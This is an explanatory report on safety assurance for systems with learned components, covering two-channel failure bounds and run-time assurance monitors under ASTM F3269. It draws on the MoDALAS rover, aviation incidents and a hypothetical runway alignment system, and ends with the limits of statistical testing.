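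Assessors can instead work with levels of confidence. Under a rule that Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo, they multiply the claimed limits on p_A and p_B and add their doubts about each. If they are 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident of the same for p_B, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. The 15% doubt is easily lost when a summary gives only the limit on failures.

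### Why a learned monitor does not qualify

A monitor that misses even one danger is not perfect. The lidar monitor described earlier missed 5% of failures even when it raised an alarm in most frames, so its p_B is 1. The bound is then p_A × 1, which gives the monitor no credit. In a follow-up paper on two-channel systems, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues likewise limit the product rule to special cases where the second channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

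Developers can still claim credit for a learned monitor, but they have to measure what share of the detector's failures it catches. If it catches 90% in tests, they can claim a tenfold reduction in unnoticed failures for conditions like those in the tests.

Putting verified software around the oracle does not solve the problem either. Engineers could prove that a short program always stops the rover when the category is 2, but the proof would not show that the category was right.

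American Airlines Flight 903 illustrates the difference. In May 1997, the aircraft, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. One of its monitors treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was in fact rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while as they struggled to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a measured property indicates a danger varies from one demand to the next, so it has to be treated as a matter of reliability, never of perfection.

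The same distinction applies to a simple program that brakes when the rover's lidar measures an object within stopping distance. The program itself could be possibly perfect. The claim that the lidar gets a reflection from every person is separate and needs tests with dark clothing, dust and people standing behind glass.

Flight 903 also shows that a monitor can itself create danger. Where a false alarm could cause serious harm, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability that the monitor has a flaw that causes false alarms should be as low as one in a million. They would accept about one in a thousand if tests also showed that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

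### What the detector and its monitor share

Even a monitor with its own sensor can lose its independence. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer that controlled fuel transfer could no longer send commands. A separate unit measured the fuel level and could generate a warning. However, the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit unless both fuel computers had failed, and the aircraft's logic did not count them as failed. The designers may have added this condition to prevent false alarms.

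Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring the distribution of fuel among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. They recommend taking the properties to monitor from the safety case, because a component can meet its own specification while the aircraft runs out of usable fuel.

MoDALAS has several shared parts that could make the detector and the oracle fail together:

| Shared part | How both could fail | Possible remedy |
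|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mud hides a worker, and the oracle does not recognize the mud | A lidar check that can stop the rover by itself |
| Training data | Neither network has learned from images of cement dust at dusk | Test images from a separate team |
| Onboard computer | An overload delays both networks | A separate processor for the brakes |
| Goal model | Nobody listed a hazard, so nobody tested for it | Requirements from a second team |

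If mud disables both networks on 1 in 1,000 drives, the chance of an undetected failure on a drive is at least 1 in 1,000, however good the networks are on the other 999. This shared failure rate is the *C* in the formula, and a reviewer should check it before the accuracy of either network.

Separate teams help with the causes of failure that a wiring diagram doesn't show. The National Academies committee wants the people who verify a learned component to write their data requirements independently of the people who build it. It also suggests having several teams independently write the system's requirements. Close agreement among them would be a good sign, though teams with the same training could still overlook the same hazard.

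### Designing to ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is the standard that deals most directly with run-time assurance. ASTM International, a standards organization, approved this edition in July 2021 to replace one from 2017. The committee wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft. No accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with functions like these, and the committee hoped the standard would offer a way to get them approved.

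The standard allows an aircraft to use a "complex function", such as a neural network, that nobody has developed to normal aviation standards. In return, everything that guards it must have enough evidence behind it to count as assured. This applies to the monitor, the switch, the fallback and an input manager, which checks data before the other parts use them. Designers must also:

- define the bounds within which the aircraft is safe, and an earlier threshold at which the fallback takes over
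- account for every delay, from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery
- ensure that exactly one source controls the output at any time, and that switching causes no harmful jolt
- detect and handle failures of the safety parts themselves
- work out the system's coverage and operate only within it

Coverage is the set of situations in which at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one fallback can deal with it:

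coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …)

Each *M* is the set of situations that one monitor handles, and each *F* is the set that one fallback handles. Suppose the rover's monitors work in daytime dust and rain, and its fallback, braking, works on slopes of up to 10 degrees. The rover should not enter a steeper ramp in the rain or a flat yard at night, because both are outside the coverage: the brakes would fail on the ramp, and no monitor works in the yard at night.

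Other points are only recommendations, such as keeping the false-alarm rate acceptable and preventing rapid switching. The standard also advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

MoDALAS would have trouble meeting F3269. Its main monitor, the oracle, is a neural network, the kind of component that needs a guard under the standard. The rover stops by setting the path planner's speed limit to zero, so the planner is part of the fallback and would have to be assured too. An input manager could check that the detector's output is recent and in the right format, but an empty list of people passes both checks even when somebody is standing in front of the rover. A lidar check connected directly to the brakes would fit the standard much better, and the oracle could then be an additional trigger for slowing down.

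### Other standards for aircraft and road vehicles

Aviation already gives explicit credit for monitors. Engineers assign each function a design assurance level, which is A if a failure could be catastrophic and lower if the consequences are milder. Littlewood and Rushby describe guidelines under which a level A system may consist of a level C main channel and a level A monitor. This shifts most of the assurance work to the monitor, so it helps only if engineers can build the monitor to level A.

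Road vehicles have separate standards. The National Academies committee explains that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires developers to support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning and to keep the safety case up to date. Its third edition, from 2023, added self-driving trucks. ISO 21448 covers hazards like the dust cloud, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full ISO standard. Such documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

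In August 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for aircraft with learned components that favors existing standards where they fit. The agency has also sponsored research on what to do where they don't. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) works through a hypothetical example. The report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy, so a manufacturer could not cite it as an approved method.

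The system keeps an aircraft lined up with the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. A filter in front of each network is meant to reject abnormal images. Because a failure could be catastrophic, the team assigned the system to level A. Using categories from the European aviation regulator, EASA, they considered one version that a pilot can override and another with no human supervision.

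Their argument has to establish three properties:

- Intent: the requirements describe what people actually want from the system.
- Correctness: the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the requirements do not call for causes no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because developers generally cannot say which requirement a given part of a network serves. Paul and colleagues instead require them to identify the ways the network could cause harm and to prevent each one, either in the component or downstream in the aircraft. One such harm could come from a wrong answer to an ordinary image. The network cannot detect this error by itself, so the flight management system compares the outputs of the three networks and must announce a failure when all three disagree for ten cycles in a row.

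This is a sensible check for one faulty network, but a weak one for errors that the networks share, because there is no announcement if two networks agree on the same wrong position. The public model in the study had an average squared error of 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions, even though night images made up a quarter of its training set. Three copies of that model could easily agree on a poor estimate after dark. The delay also matters, because at 40 m/s and ten cycles a second, the aircraft would travel 40 meters before any announcement. In the version without a pilot, an announcement alone would not steer it back.

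The example requirements also have a gap, because they call for the networks to compute the aircraft's angle to the runway but not its distance from the centerline. An aircraft could satisfy them while rolling parallel to the centerline at the edge of the runway. Paul and colleagues present the requirements as illustrations and chose triple redundancy as a simple example of a safeguard.

They also leave several problems to future work, including how to detect a network's failures during operation, define an abnormal image for the filter, and estimate a network's probability of failure. Without that estimate, engineers have no p_A to put into the two-channel formula.

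### Verified properties, tests and confidence scores

Three networks that agree on a poor estimate at night might also report high confidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Xi Zheng and colleagues, argues against letting a single confidence score or anomaly detector determine when a fallback takes over. The decision should rest on properties engineers have verified and on conditions in which tests have shown the component to fail.

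For the rover, such a rule could be

brake if v · t + v² / (2a) ≥ R(dust)

The rule requires the rover's stopping distance to be within R(dust), the distance out to which the detector met its recall target in tests with that much dust. Given accurate figures for the rover's delay and brakes, engineers can prove that it stops within R if it obeys the rule, but they can get R only from tests. They can't get either the proof or R from a confidence score of 0.9.

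Zheng and colleagues accept that a threshold set by testing is still empirical, even when the monitor that uses it has been formally verified. They also point out that formal reasoning can be valid and still reach a wrong conclusion about the road if the perception system has missed a pedestrian.

The National Academies committee puts more weight on this limitation. It is unclear how to formally define an image that contains a car. Existing proofs about image networks cover only restricted changes, such as small alterations to pixels, and don't scale to large networks. The committee therefore describes verification of perception as "forced to rely on testing". On this view, statistical evidence has to be enough for some claims because no other evidence is available.

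These positions are closer than they first appear, since both depend on tests to establish what the detector can see. What matters more is how low a failure probability the case has to support. If a system has no failures in *n* independent, realistic tests, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/*n*:

| Claimed failure probability | Tests needed without a failure |
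|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to demonstrate by testing a probability of failure as low as about 1 in 10,000. That could be enough for a slow rover with a lidar brake as a backup. Aviation's target is far stricter, at one in a billion per flight hour, and demonstrating it would take about 340,000 years of failure-free flying. Hartsell and colleagues also judge that test data alone is generally insufficient for safety-critical systems. Most of the assurance for the runway system would therefore have to come from something simpler than the networks, such as an independent measurement of position.

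Retraining the detector makes the old test results unreliable as evidence for the new version. Zheng and colleagues propose continuous assurance cases, which link each claim to its evidence and the assumptions behind that evidence. If the rover's developers retrain the detector, they have to measure R again and retest the oracle, but the proof about braking still holds. The approach works only if they know which version of the detector produced each result. Hartsell and colleagues' tools therefore store the trained networks, data and test results together, so a reviewer can trace a recall figure to the network and images it came from.
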